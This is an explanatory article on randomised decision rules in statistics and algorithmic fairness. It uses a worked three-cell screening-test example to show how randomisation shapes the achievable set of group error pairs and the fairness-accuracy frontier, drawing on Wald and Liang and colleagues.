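# Randomised decision rules and the trade-off between group errors

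## What a randomised decision rule is

A randomised decision rule takes the available information about a person and returns a probability for each possible decision, whereas an ordinary rule returns the decision itself. A clinic with a randomised rule might enrol every patient with a high test result in a care programme, turn away every patient with a low one, and toss a coin for those in between. Statisticians worked out the theory in the middle of the twentieth century, mostly for choosing between hypotheses, but practitioners seldom used such rules. Researchers have since returned to them to study how a single rule divides its mistakes between two groups of people.

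That division can be uneven. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026) analysed it in general terms in *Algorithm Design*, and their earlier working paper (2021) cites real cases. Obermeyer and colleagues found that patients of different races with the same score from a healthcare algorithm had substantially different health risks. Angwin and Larson found that an algorithm for predicting reoffending had twice the false-positive rate for Black defendants as for White defendants.

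### Covariates, types, groups and errors

The vocabulary here mostly follows Liang and colleagues. The covariates, X, are the information about a person that the rule takes as input, such as blood tests, past hospital visits and family history. The type, Y, is the fact that should determine the decision but that the decision-maker cannot see, such as whether the person needs treatment. Here Y is 1 if they do and 0 if they do not. The group, G, is either r (red) or b (blue). X has finitely many possible values, and each value is called a cell. The rule cannot distinguish between people in the same cell.

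The framework does not restrict how X, Y and G are related, so it can cover different kinds of problems. The covariates might reveal, or nearly reveal, a person's group, as data on shopping habits do for gender. Rich students might score higher on a test than poor students of equal ability because they had better preparation. Or the same covariate might predict Y well in one group and poorly in the other. Health-care costs, for example, predict health needs better for White patients than for Black patients.

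The decision, d, is 0 (do not enrol) or 1 (enrol). A loss function ℓ(d, y) measures the harm of making decision d for a person of type y. The simplest is 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. It counts every mistake equally, which is often too crude. For example, an exercise in the MIT lecture notes of Dudley (2003), *Decision Theory and Testing Simple Hypotheses*, sets the cost of an overlooked disease at $600,000 and that of a false alarm at $500. All the worked numbers below still use 0-1 loss because it keeps the arithmetic short.

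A decision rule is a function a(x) that gives the probability of decision 1 for people in cell x. To apply it, the clinic draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each person and enrols the person if the number is at most a(x). A deterministic rule is the special case in which every a(x) is 0 or 1, so everyone in a cell gets the same decision.

The group error e_g(a) is the average expected loss among members of group g under rule a. With 0-1 loss it is the share of the group that the rule can be expected to get wrong. Write p_g(x) for the share of group g in cell x, and q_g(x) for the share of those people whose type is 1. Then

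e_g(a) = sum over all cells x of p_g(x) × [ a(x) × (1 − q_g(x)) + (1 − a(x)) × q_g(x) ]

The first term in the square brackets is the chance of enrolling someone who does not need the programme, and the second is the chance of leaving out someone who does. The subscript g appears on p and q but not on a, so unless the group is one of the covariates, a red person and a blue person in the same cell have the same probability of enrolment, however different their needs.

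### A screening test with three results

The example used throughout has invented numbers. A clinic gives everyone a screening test whose result is low, middle or high, and decides whether to enrol each person in a care programme. The test result is the only covariate. The two groups have the same distribution of results, but a given result means something different in each group. There are two alternative sets of figures for blue people, case 1 and case 2, because they give the trade-off between the groups different shapes.

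| Test result | Share of each group | Red people who need the programme | Blue people who need it, case 1 | Blue people who need it, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Middle | 20% | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| High | 40% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Start with the deterministic rule that enrols people with a high result and nobody else, so that a(low) = 0, a(middle) = 0 and a(high) = 1. Out of 1,000 red people, 400 have a low result, and the rule misses the 40 of them who need the programme. Another 200 have a middle result, and the rule misses 80. Of the 400 with a high result, 40 get a place they do not need. That makes 160 mistakes, or a red error of 0.16. In the formula:

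e_r = 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.16

The same rule has a higher error among blue people. In case 1 it makes 120 + 140 + 80 = 340 mistakes out of 1,000, an error of 0.34. In case 2 it makes 40 + 180 + 40 = 260, an error of 0.26.

Setting a(middle) to 0.5 changes nothing for people with low or high results, so only the 200 people in each group's middle cell need recounting. Among the red ones, 80 need the programme and 120 do not. A coin toss would leave out on average 40 of those who need it and enrol 60 of those who do not, so expected mistakes rise from 80 to 100 and the red error rises to 0.18. Among the blue ones in case 1, 140 need the programme and 60 do not, so expected mistakes fall from 140 to 70 + 30 = 100 and the blue error falls to 0.30. In case 2, expected mistakes fall from 180 to 90 + 10 = 100 and the blue error falls to 0.18.

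The number 100 recurs because a fair coin is wrong half the time, whatever the share of people in need, so it produces the same error in the middle cell for both groups. In case 2 the groups already have equal errors in the other two cells, so the coin makes their total errors equal, at 0.18 each.

The number a(x) is part of the rule, and someone has to choose it; it is not a prediction. Setting a(middle) to 0.5 does not imply that half of the people with a middle result need the programme; in case 2 the true figures are 0.4 for red people and 0.9 for blue. An estimate of need is an input to the choice of a rule, but it is generally unwise to copy the need rate into the rule. Suppose the clinic served only red people and enrolled those with a middle result with probability 0.4, to match their rate of need. It would be wrong about 48% of them (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4), whereas turning all of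 them away would be wrong about only 40%.

### Where the idea comes from

The statistician Abraham Wald gave the general definition in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). In the problem he set out, an experimenter must choose a decision without knowing which of several probability distributions generated the data, and the loss depends on both the decision and the true distribution. A non-randomised decision function assigns a decision to each possible sample, while a randomised one assigns a probability distribution over decisions, from which one is then drawn at random. Wald treated non-randomised functions as a special case of randomised ones, with probability 1 on a single decision, just as a deterministic rule is one whose probabilities are all 0 or 1.

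Wald also treated the problem as a game between the experimenter and Nature, in which Nature chooses the true distribution. In the theory of such games, which John von Neumann had developed, a player may use a mixed strategy, meaning a random draw among the available moves. A randomised decision function is a mixed strategy for the experimenter. The two-group problem has nearly the same mathematics, with a rule's errors among red people and among blue people taking the place of its expected losses under two distributions. The difference is that Wald's experimenter faces only one of the distributions and does not know which, while a clinic sees patients from both groups.

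The benefit of randomising is clearest in the textbook case of testing one hypothesis against another. In an example from Dudley, the outcomes 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities 0.8, 0.05 and 0.15 under hypothesis P, and 0.008, 0.002 and 0.99 under hypothesis Q. Suppose a scientist wants to reject P wrongly no more than 5% of the time. The only deterministic test within that limit that ever rejects P does so on outcome 1, and when Q is true it detects Q with probability only 0.002. Outcome 2 is much stronger evidence for Q, but a test that always rejected P on outcome 2 would do so wrongly 15% of the time when P is true. If the test instead rejects P on outcome 2 with probability one third, the rate of wrong rejection is exactly 5% and the probability of detecting Q is 0.33.

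Scientists rarely use randomised tests. Dudley remarks that an experimenter would not want a conclusion to depend on a random number unrelated to the experiment. The value of randomised tests is mainly theoretical, since they make it possible to state cleanly which tests are best.

The example also depends on how coarse the data are, because randomisation matters most when a rule cannot tell many different people apart. Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz (1951) proved in *Elimination of Randomization in Certain Statistical Decision Procedures and Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* that with finitely many distributions and decisions, and with data so fine that no single value has positive probability, some deterministic rule always matches a given randomised one. If the clinic's test gave a continuous laboratory reading instead of three results, the clinic could therefore produce the same two group errors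 as the coin by enrolling exactly the people whose readings fell in a particular set, though that set might follow no medical logic.

Sixty years later randomised rules reappeared in computer science, where their purpose was not the one they had in hypothesis testing but to protect the people being classified. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) defined a classifier as a mapping from individuals to probability distributions over outcomes, and required that similar individuals get similar distributions. Their running example is an advertising network that sorted visitors to a website into 66 market segments, which a credit card company then used to choose which card to offer. The company can still pursue its own aims through the loss function, which the classifier minimises as far as the requirement allows, but it cannot give two people who are nearly alike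 very different chances of being offered a particular card.

Liang and colleagues moved the focus from individuals to groups, and they define a randomised rule slightly differently, as a lottery over deterministic rules. With three test results and two decisions there are eight deterministic rules, and a randomised rule draws one of them with fixed probabilities. Flipping a coin for middle results is equivalent to drawing "enrol high" or "enrol middle and high" at even odds. The two definitions lead to the same group errors because the formula depends only on the overall chance of enrolment in each cell, an equivalence Wald had already noted in the statistical setting. The achievable errors can differ when the designer may use only some deterministic rules, such as linear ones, because lotteries over those rules may not produce every a(x). The definitions also differ in practice, since one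 draw for the whole clinic applies the same rule to every patient, while a separate draw for each patient may not.

### The single person and the two groups

Randomising the decision about a single person never lowers the chance of a mistake. Suppose the person needs the programme with probability q and the clinic enrols them with probability a. The chance of a mistake is q + a × (1 − 2q), which changes linearly from q to 1 − q as a goes from 0 to 1. It is therefore lowest at one end of that range, so either enrolling or not enrolling is at least as good as randomising. Randomising does equally well only when q is one half, and then every value of a gives the same chance of a mistake. The argument works for any loss function, because the expected loss from randomising is a weighted average of the expected losses from enrolling and not enrolling, and an average is never smaller than the smaller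 of the two.

Dudley shows that a statistician with fixed prior probabilities and fixed losses can always find a best test that does not randomise. In *Why Be Random?*, the philosopher Thomas Icard (2021) gives the example of a driver at a stop sign at an empty intersection who wonders whether a patrol officer is watching. On the standard Bayesian view, Icard writes, the driver may decide by tossing a coin only if stopping and driving on look equally attractive. He also notes that people in several fields have offered other reasons for acting at random.

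The screening test seems to supply one. In case 2, the coin is a poor choice for every person who faces it, because it is wrong 50% of the time. A red person with a middle result has a 0.4 chance of needing the programme, so turning them away is wrong only 40% of the time. Enrolling a blue person with a middle result is wrong only 10% of the time. Even a doctor who did not know the patient's group would do better without the coin. If the groups are equally large, 65% of people with a middle result need a place, so the doctor should enrol them all. Yet that rule gives red people an error of 0.20 and blue people 0.10, and "enrol high" gives them 0.16 and 0.26. The rule with the coin gives both groups an error of 0.18, so it is the only one of the three that equalises the group errors, and it also has the smallest error for the worse-off group.

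The best decision for one person never needs randomisation, but the best rule for two groups might. Whether it does depends on the achievable set, the set of all pairs of group errors that some rule can produce from the given covariates.

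## Computing the group errors that rules can achieve

The screening test has only three cells, but a(x) can take any value from 0 to 1 in each of them, so the clinic has infinitely many rules to choose from. A handful of numbers is still enough to work out every error pair these rules produce, because group error is linear in the probabilities a(x). For a general loss function the formula is

e_g(a) = sum over all cells x of p_g(x) × [ a(x) × L_g(1, x) + (1 − a(x)) × L_g(0, x) ]

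Here L_g(d, x) is the average loss from decision d among members of group g in cell x. With 0-1 loss, L_g(1, x) is 1 − q_g(x) and L_g(0, x) is q_g(x), which gives back the earlier formula. Collecting the terms that contain a(x) leads to a simpler form:

e_g(a) = e_g(enrol nobody) + sum over all cells x of a(x) × Δ_g(x)

where Δ_g(x) = p_g(x) × [ L_g(1, x) − L_g(0, x) ]

The effect of cell x on group g, written Δ_g(x), is the change in the group's error when everyone in the cell moves from "do not enrol" to "enrol", so a negative effect means that enrolling the cell is good for the group. Liang and colleagues use the same quantity in the 2024 draft of their paper, but they make a sign error and give decision 1 as the group's best when the effect is zero or positive.

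Linearity means that each cell adds its own amount to the error whatever the clinic does in the other cells, and that enrolling half of a cell has half the effect of enrolling all of it. With 0-1 loss the effect is p_g(x) × (1 − 2q_g(x)). In case 1 of the screening test this gives:

| Test result | Effect on the red error | Effect on the blue error |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.4 × (1 − 0.2) = +0.32 | 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = +0.16 |
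| Middle | 0.2 × (1 − 0.8) = +0.04 | 0.2 × (1 − 1.4) = −0.08 |
| High | 0.4 × (1 − 1.8) = −0.32 | 0.4 × (1 − 1.6) = −0.24 |

The same decision is best for both groups in the low and high cells. In the middle cell, enrolling everyone instead of no one raises the red error by 0.04 and lowers the blue error by 0.08. Tossing a coin to decide enrolment in that cell therefore raises the red error by 0.02 and lowers the blue error by 0.04.

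### Eight points and a hexagon

An error pair (red, blue) is a point on a graph, with the red error on the horizontal axis and the blue error on the vertical axis. A cell's two effects form an arrow. The middle cell's arrow, for example, goes 0.04 to the right and 0.08 down. The rule that enrols nobody has the error pair (0.48, 0.58), and any other rule's error pair is that point plus a fraction a(x) of each cell's arrow.

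A deterministic rule follows each arrow either all the way or not at all. Three digits identify each of the eight deterministic rules. They give the decisions for low, middle and high results, in that order, so 011 turns away people with low results and enrols everyone else.

| Rule | Who gets a place | Error pair | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Nobody | (0.48, 0.58) | Corner |
| 001 | High | (0.16, 0.34) | Corner |
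| 010 | Middle | (0.52, 0.50) | Inside |
| 011 | Middle and high | (0.20, 0.26) | Corner |
| 100 | Low | (0.80, 0.74) | Corner |
| 101 | Low and high | (0.48, 0.50) | Inside |
| 110 | Low and middle | (0.84, 0.66) | Corner |
| 111 | Everybody | (0.52, 0.42) | Corner |

The six corners form a hexagon. Going anticlockwise, they are 001, 011, 111, 110, 100 and 000. Each side changes the decision in exactly one cell, and each cell's arrow appears twice, once forwards and once backwards, so opposite sides are parallel and equally long. The hexagon is also symmetrical about (0.50, 0.50), the point a clinic would get by tossing a fair coin for everyone. This is because, for a rule and its exact opposite, such as 001 and 110, one gets right everyone the other gets wrong, so their red errors add up to 1, and so do their blue errors.

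We can find the edges of the polygon without listing every deterministic rule, which would be tedious for a test with many cells. We start at the leftmost point, which is the rule that makes the best decision for red people in every cell (here 001). We reverse any arrow that points left, because that cell's decision can now only change in the other direction. We then lay the arrows end to end in order of increasing slope. In case 1, the order is the middle arrow (slope −2), the low arrow (0.5) and the reversed high arrow (0.75). They lead from 001 through 011 and 111 to 110, tracing the lower edge, which contains the rules worth choosing between. The same arrows in the opposite order trace the upper edge.

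This construction also explains why most deterministic rules are not corners. Each cell adds two sides, so n cells give at most 2n corners, while there are 2 to the power n deterministic rules. A test with ten possible results has 1,024 deterministic rules, at most 20 of which are corners. Cells with parallel arrows share their sides, which reduces the number of corners further. In case 2 the low arrow is (0.32, 0.32) and the high arrow is (−0.32, −0.32), so the hexagon becomes a parallelogram with corners at 001, 011, 110 and 100.

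### What randomising adds

If the clinic may not randomise, the eight points are all it can have. Suppose it wanted an error of 0.30 for red people and 0.35 for blue people. No deterministic rule produces that pair, but a randomised one does. Enrol everyone with a high result, which brings the errors to (0.16, 0.34), and then solve for the other two probabilities:

0.32 × a(low) + 0.04 × a(middle) = 0.14

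0.16 × a(low) − 0.08 × a(middle) = 0.01

The solution is a(middle) = 0.6 and a(low) = 0.3625. Rule 011 is better for both groups than this solution, but the same method works for any point in the hexagon, so the achievable set includes the interior as well as the outline.

Rule 101, one of the two deterministic rules in the interior, gives red people an error of 0.48. Among all rules with that red error, the blue error ranges from 0.40 (enrol everyone with a middle or high result, and people with a low result with probability 0.875) to 0.58 (enrol nobody). Rule 101 gives 0.50. Many other rules have the same pair of errors as rule 101, including one that enrols people with low, middle and high results with probabilities 0.3125, 0.5 and 0.375. Those two rules would look quite different to a patient, but nobody who saw only the group errors could tell them apart. On the outline of this hexagon,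 however, each point comes from exactly one choice of the three probabilities.

### Why there are no gaps or dents

Liang and colleagues prove in Lemma A.1 of their paper that the achievable set is always a closed and convex polygon when there are finitely many cells. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. To prove convexity, we can mix any two rules, a and a′, by setting the enrolment probability in every cell to λ × a(x) + (1 − λ) × a′(x), where λ is between 0 and 1. This probability is also between 0 and 1, so the mixture is a valid rule. Since group error is linear in the probabilities, the errors of the mixed rule are λ times the errors of a plus (1 − λ) times the errors of a′, in both groups at once. As λ goes from 0 to 1, these errors trace the straight line between the points for the two original rules.

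The rest of the lemma follows from the shape of the set of rules. With three cells, a rule is a point in a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1, and the eight deterministic rules are the cube's corners. Every point of a cube is a weighted average of its corners, so every achievable error pair is a weighted average of the eight deterministic pairs. These averages form a polygon, which includes its edges because the cube does. The 2023 draft reaches the same conclusion with a formal version of the arrow construction, in which each cell contributes a line segment and the achievable set is the sum of those segments.

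Statisticians valued this property long before anyone applied it to groups of people. A minimax strategy is one with the smallest possible worst-case loss. Dvoretzky and colleagues observed that the general proofs that such a strategy exists depend on convexity, which randomising can provide. Without randomising, an optimum that lies between the eight separate points cannot be achieved.

When the covariates are continuous, the achievable set is still convex but may not be a polygon, because as the number of cells grows, each arrow gets shorter and the outline can bend into a smooth curve. Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, allow continuous covariates and start from the fact that the set is closed, bounded and convex whenever the loss is bounded. They describe the set by its support function, which gives how far the set extends in each direction.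 A convex set is exactly the region within all of those limits, so the support function determines it completely. The function is also easy to compute, because the distance the whole set extends in a given direction is the sum of the distances its cells extend in that direction.

If the covariates include the group, each cell contains people from one group only, so its arrow is horizontal or vertical. Liang and colleagues show that the achievable set is then a rectangle. In case 1 of the screening test, a clinic that could treat the groups separately could combine any error from 0.16 to 0.84 for red people with any error from 0.26 to 0.74 for blue people. The hexagon fits inside that rectangle and touches all four sides. A clinic that must treat red and blue people with the same result alike cannot reach the error pairs inside the rectangle but outside the hexagon.

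At the other extreme, the polygon can collapse into a line segment. In an example from the 2023 draft, a score is either 0 or 1, half of each group gets each score, and the score is correct for three quarters of one group and two thirds of the other. The arrow for score 0 is (1/4, 1/6) and the arrow for score 1 is its reverse, (−1/4, −1/6). Every rule's pair of errors lies on the line segment from (1/4, 1/3) to (3/4, 2/3), so the two errors rise and fall together.

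### One probability per cell, or a lottery over rules

Liang and colleagues gave each cell its own probability in their 2023 draft, as Liu and Molinari do, and switched to a lottery over deterministic rules in 2024. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) also assigns probabilities to cells, but lets them differ between groups. When every deterministic rule is allowed, any rule with cell probabilities has a corresponding lottery with the same group errors, and vice versa.

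Under a lottery, the probability of enrolment in each cell is the sum of the probabilities of the rules that enrol that cell. Suppose the clinic draws 001 or 011 with probability 0.4 each, and 000 or 111 with probability 0.1 each. Only 111 enrols people with low results, so their probability of enrolment is 0.1. People with middle results are enrolled under 011 and 111, with total probability 0.5, and people with high results are enrolled under every rule except 000, with total probability 0.9. The weighted average of the four error pairs is (0.244, 0.34), and the formula with a(low) = 0.1, a(middle) = 0.5 and a(high) = 0.9 gives the same pair.

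More than one lottery over rules can give the same enrolment probabilities a(x). The clinic could draw a single random number between 0 and 1 and enrol every cell whose a(x) is at least that large, which reproduces the lottery above. Or it could draw a separate number for each cell, which gives a lottery over all eight rules: 001 and 011 with probability 0.405 each, 000, 010, 101 and 111 with probability 0.045 each, and 100 and 110 with probability 0.005 each. The average group errors are again (0.244, 0.34). The two lotteries differ in how decisions in different cells are correlated. This doesn't affect the group errors, because each person is in only one cell, but it can matter to the people subject to the rule.

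Game theorists call the same pair of definitions mixed and behavioural strategies. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Intrinsic Form* (2020) describes a player with a mixed strategy as randomising once, before the game, to pick a complete plan, and a player with a behavioural strategy as randomising again at every move. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that the two produce the same outcomes as long as the player never forgets anything. They can differ for a forgetful player, such as a driver who has to leave a motorway at the second exit but cannot tell the exits apart or remember whether one has already gone by. A plan fixed in advance can only be "leave" or "carry on", and neither gets the driver home, so choosing between them at random fails too. Tossing a fair coin at each exit succeeds a quarter of the time. The screening problem avoids this difficulty because the clinic makes one decision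 about each person and has nothing to remember.

The result holds well beyond three test results. According to *On the risk-equivalence of two methods of randomization in statistics*, under fairly general conditions, every lottery over non-randomised decision functions has a counterpart that randomises each decision separately and has the same expected loss under every possible distribution. The converse also holds. The argument relies on a theorem of Choquet, which represents the points of a suitable convex set as averages of its extreme points, as with the cube and its eight corners. The result applies to problems in which the statistician does not gather data in stages.

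### When only some rules are allowed

The equivalence depends on the designer being free to use every deterministic rule, and many designers are not. A clinic may insist on a cut-off so that nobody loses a place by scoring higher, and a bank may use only linear rules, which approve everyone whose weighted sum of covariates passes a threshold.

Cut-off rules show a mild form of the problem. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) defines a randomised threshold classifier as a probability distribution over cut-offs. A person's chance of a positive decision is the probability that their score clears the cut-off, so it never falls as the score rises. In the screening test the cut-off rules are 000, 001, 011 and 111. Lotteries over them can produce any probabilities with a(low) ≤ a(middle) ≤ a(high), and their error pairs fill the quadrilateral with those four rules as corners,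 which is exactly half of the hexagon. The clinic loses little by giving up the other half, since 011 has lower errors for both groups than any point in it. But if the clinic also allowed any probability in any cell, the restriction to cut-offs would have no effect, because the clinic could set a(low) to 1 and the other two to 0.

Restricting the designer to linear rules can make the achievable errors much worse. Suppose a clinic has two yes-or-no tests, and each of the four combinations of results covers a quarter of each group. Red people need the programme when exactly one test is positive, and blue people need it when the first test is positive. A designer who may choose any probability for each combination can enrol everyone with exactly one positive result and no one else, for a red error of 0 and a blue error of 0.5. No linear rule can do this, because if each positive result alone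 has enough weight to pass the threshold, two together pass it as well. Every linear rule therefore gets at least one of the four combinations wrong for red people, a red error of at least 0.25. A lottery over linear rules averages their errors, so its red error is also at least 0.25. The rule "enrol anyone with a positive result" already achieves that without a lottery, with an error of 0.25 for each group.

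Randomising over linear rules can still help in another way. Four linear rules each make mistakes about red people in just one cell, which is different for each rule. Drawing one of them at random gives every red person a 75% chance of the right decision. *Probabilistic Invariant Learning with Randomized Linear Classifiers* (2023) builds on this kind of advantage. The random classifier only has to favour the right answer on every input, because the user can draw several classifiers and take a majority vote. With three draws, the red error in this example falls from 25% to about 16%, and with more draws it approaches zero. But a majority vote among linear rules is generally not a linear rule or a lottery over linear rules, so a bank that has to use linear rules for legal or practical reasons could not adopt it.

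The lottery definition has the advantage of keeping the achievable set convex whatever rules are allowed. The set consists of every weighted average of the error pairs those rules produce, known as their convex hull. Liang and colleagues use this to estimate the set for linear rules on two medical datasets. They search for the best linear rule under many weightings of the two group errors, estimate each rule's errors on held-out data, and take the convex hull of the resulting points. The arrow construction no longer applies, and the outline need not have parallel sides or a centre of symmetry, as the quadrilateral of cut-off rules shows.

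A designer who prefers one probability per cell has to restrict the probabilities, and the proof of convexity can then fail. A common choice is a logistic curve, an S-shaped function that turns a weighted sum of covariates into a probability. The average of two logistic curves is generally not a logistic curve, so the mixed rule in the proof of Lemma A.1 may not be one of the allowed rules, and convexity would need a separate proof. This also affects estimation, because Liu and Molinari's method extends to other settings only where the achievable set is convex.

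## Finding the frontier of group errors

The hexagon contains every error pair that the clinic can achieve, and most of them are poor choices. Rule 101, which enrols people with low and high results, gives red people an error of 0.48 and blue people an error of 0.50. Rule 001 lowers these errors to 0.16 and 0.34. One pair Pareto-dominates another if neither group's error is higher and at least one is lower, so the errors of rule 001 Pareto-dominate those of rule 101. The Pareto frontier is the set of achievable pairs that no other achievable pair Pareto-dominates.

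A designer who dislikes inequality might not accept that comparison, since rule 001 leaves a gap of 0.18 between the groups and rule 101 leaves a gap of only 0.02. Liang and colleagues therefore define a more demanding standard, fairness-accuracy dominance, or FA dominance for short. A pair (e_r, e_b) FA-dominates a pair (e_r′, e_b′) if

e_r ≤ e_r′, e_b ≤ e_b′ and |e_r − e_b| ≤ |e_r′ − e_b′|

and at least one of the three inequalities is strict. By this standard rule 001 does not beat rule 101, because it widens the gap. Rule 101 is still not worth using, though. The clinic can also achieve (0.32, 0.32), which has lower errors for both groups and no gap at all.

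The fairness-accuracy frontier is the set of achievable pairs that no other achievable pair FA-dominates. It always contains the whole Pareto frontier, because a pair that FA-dominates another also Pareto-dominates it. The dominating pair must lower at least one group's error, since two pairs with the same errors also have the same gap. FA-dominance is stricter than Pareto dominance, so it rules out fewer pairs and can leave a longer frontier.

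Designers with very different aims can accept FA dominance, including those who want the fewest mistakes overall, those who look only at the worse-off group, and those who want the smallest gap between groups and use total mistakes to break ties. Liang and colleagues also prove that each point on the fairness-accuracy frontier is the single best choice for some designer who accepts FA dominance, so removing any point would rule out some designer's best choice.

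### Balanced and skewed covariates

Three points determine where the frontier runs. The red-optimal point has the lowest achievable error for red people, with ties going to the point with the lowest blue error. The blue-optimal point is defined the same way with the groups exchanged. The fairness-optimal point has the smallest gap between the two group errors, with ties going to lower errors. In the screening test, the three points are as follows, with the red error first in each pair.

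| | Red-optimal point | Blue-optimal point | Fairness-optimal point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | (0.16, 0.34) | (0.20, 0.26) | (0.32, 0.32) |
| Case 2 | (0.16, 0.26) | (0.20, 0.10) | (0.18, 0.18) |

In case 1, red people have the lower error even at the point that is best for blue people. Liang and colleagues call such covariates group-skewed, here towards red. In case 2, each group has the lower error at its own optimal point, and they call these covariates group-balanced. On the graph, the two group-optimal points lie on the same side of the line of equal errors in case 1 and on opposite sides in case 2. Covariates also count as balanced if the two points coincide on the line, and as skewed if only one of them is on it.

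This property settles the shape of the frontier. Theorem 1 of Liang and colleagues has two parts:

- If the covariates are group-balanced, the fairness-accuracy frontier is the Pareto frontier, which is the lower edge of the achievable set between the two group-optimal points.
- If the covariates are skewed towards a group, the fairness-accuracy frontier starts at that group's optimal point, follows the whole Pareto frontier, and continues along the edge to the fairness-optimal point.

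From any point inside the polygon, the clinic can lower both errors by the same small amount without leaving the polygon. This keeps the gap the same, so the new pair FA-dominates the old one, and the old one cannot be on the frontier. The same argument rules out every part of the outline from which a diagonal move down and to the left leads into the polygon. In case 1, this leaves the edges running from 001 through 011 and 111 to 110.

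The part of this remaining edge beyond (0.32, 0.32) is not on the frontier either. Red people have the higher error there, so the clinic can move straight left into the polygon, lowering their error and narrowing the gap without changing the error for blue people.

The points between (0.20, 0.26) and (0.32, 0.32) are on the frontier, although (0.20, 0.26) has lower errors for both groups. Blue people have the higher error on this stretch, so a change that lowers the red error must lower the blue error by at least as much, or the gap grows. The edge here has a slope of one half, so if the clinic lowers the red error by 0.01, it can lower the blue error by at most 0.005. No achievable point therefore FA-dominates these points. The same argument works wherever the edge rises with a slope below 1, as it always does on the way to the fairness-optimal point. At a slope of 1 or more, moving further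 along the edge would raise both errors without narrowing the gap.

There is no such stretch when covariates are balanced. In case 2, blue people already have the lower error at the blue-optimal point. Moving further right along the edge would raise both errors, and the clinic could always do better by lowering the red error alone, so the frontier ends at (0.20, 0.10).

The theorem requires only that the achievable set be closed and convex. It therefore also holds when the designer is limited to linear rules, or to any other collection of rules, as long as the designer may randomise over them.

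Corollary 1 of Liang and colleagues uses the theorem to test whether it can ever make sense to accept higher errors for both groups. If the fairness-optimal point differs from both group-optimal points, the covariates are skewed if and only if the frontier contains two points where one has lower errors for both groups but a larger gap between those errors. The condition on the fairness-optimal point matters little with 0-1 loss, because tossing a fair coin for everyone gives each group an error of 0.5. Equal errors are therefore always achievable, so the fairness-optimal point can coincide with a group-optimal point only if the errors there are already equal. Under other loss functions, the whole achievable set may lie on one side of the equal-error line.

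Equalising the group errors in case 1 raises both of them substantially. Between (0.20, 0.26) and (0.32, 0.32), each percentage point cut from the gap adds two points to the red error and one to the blue. With skewed covariates, a designer who cares enough about the gap would accept these increases, though whether anyone should is a separate question.

This matters for disputes about whether to ignore available data. Some doctors recommend removing race from clinical prediction algorithms even though they accept that it helps to predict the needs of patients in every group, and some university admissions committees have stopped considering test scores. Liang and colleagues argue that if the covariates are skewed, the two sides may be putting different weights on fairness, but if the covariates are balanced, no weight on fairness can justify a policy that raises both groups' errors.

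### Switching one cell at a time

Proposition 2 of Liang and colleagues gives the rules that produce the frontier, provided the designer may choose any probability in any cell. These rules follow the lower edge of the polygon one arrow at a time, and they depend only on each cell's effects on the two groups, Δ_r(x) and Δ_b(x). The procedure, starting from the red side, is:

1. Give every cell the decision that is best for red people: enrol if Δ_r(x) is negative and turn away if it is positive. If Δ_r(x) is zero, take the decision that is best for blue people and leave it alone from then on.
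2. Order the other cells by the ratio h(x) = Δ_b(x) / Δ_r(x), with the most negative ratio first.
3. Reverse the decisions one cell at a time in that order. The errors after each reversal are a corner of the frontier, and mixing the rules before and after the reversal gives the points in between.
4. After the last cell with a negative ratio, compare the errors. If red people now have the higher error, stop. If blue people do, continue with the cells whose ratios are at least 0 but below 1, until the errors are equal or no such cells remain.

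If the error for blue people under the starting rule is no higher than the error for red people, the covariates are not skewed towards red, and the designer should swap the roles of the two groups and start from the blue-optimal rule.

A negative ratio means that the better decision for one group in a cell is worse for the other. Its size is the reduction in the blue error for each unit added to the red error, and the order starts with the cells where this reduction is largest. A positive ratio means that the same decision is better for both groups. Reversing that decision raises both errors, and it narrows the gap only if the blue error rises less than the red error, which is why the ratio must be below 1.

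In case 1 the ratios are the slopes of the three arrows: −2 for the middle cell, 0.5 for the low cell and 0.75 for the high cell. The red-optimal rule is 001, with errors (0.16, 0.34). Switching the middle cell to "enrol" gives rule 011, the blue-optimal point, with errors (0.20, 0.26). Blue people still have the higher error, so the clinic moves on to the low cell. Enrolling everyone with a low result would give errors of (0.52, 0.42), and red people would then have the higher error. The current gap is 0.06 and a full switch changes it by 0.16, so the clinic should enrol people with low results with probability 0.06 / 0.16 = 3/8 to equalise the errors.

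Out of every 1,000 people in each group, that rule enrols everyone with a middle or high result and about 150 of the 400 with a low result. Among red people, it misses 25 who need the programme and enrols 135 + 120 + 40 = 295 who do not, a total of 320 mistakes. Among blue people, it misses 75 who need the programme and enrols 105 + 60 + 80 = 245 who do not, also a total of 320.

The order matters because if the clinic had closed the gap by turning away people with high results, it would have had to turn away three quarters of them, and both groups would have had an error of 0.44 instead of 0.32.

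Case 2 needs only one switch. The middle cell has a ratio of −0.16 / 0.04 = −4, and reversing the decision there moves the errors from (0.16, 0.26) to (0.20, 0.10). The coin toss that gives both groups an error of 0.18 lies halfway between these two points.

The order of cells also matters among those on which the groups disagree. Suppose that in case 2 a better test splits the middle result into lower and upper halves, each covering 10% of each group. In the lower half, 35% of red people and 85% of blue people need the programme, and in the upper half 45% and 95% do. The overall figures for the middle cell stay the same. The effects are (0.03, −0.07) in the lower half and (0.01, −0.09) in the upper half, with ratios of about −2.3 and −9.

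The procedure switches the upper half first, which takes the errors from (0.16, 0.26) to (0.17, 0.17), and then the lower half, which takes them to (0.20, 0.10). Switching the lower half first would also equalise the errors, but at 0.19 for each group. Tossing a coin for everyone with a middle result still gives 0.18 for each group. The finer test gives the clinic a deterministic rule that equalises the errors and makes fewer mistakes than the coin.

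The procedure switches one cell at a time, so a rule that randomises in at most one cell can reach any point on the frontier, however many results the test has.

With a continuous laboratory reading there are too many cells to switch one by one, but weights on the two errors do the same job. To minimise w_r × e_r + w_b × e_b, the clinic should enrol exactly the people whose reading x satisfies

w_r × Δ_r(x) + w_b × Δ_b(x) < 0

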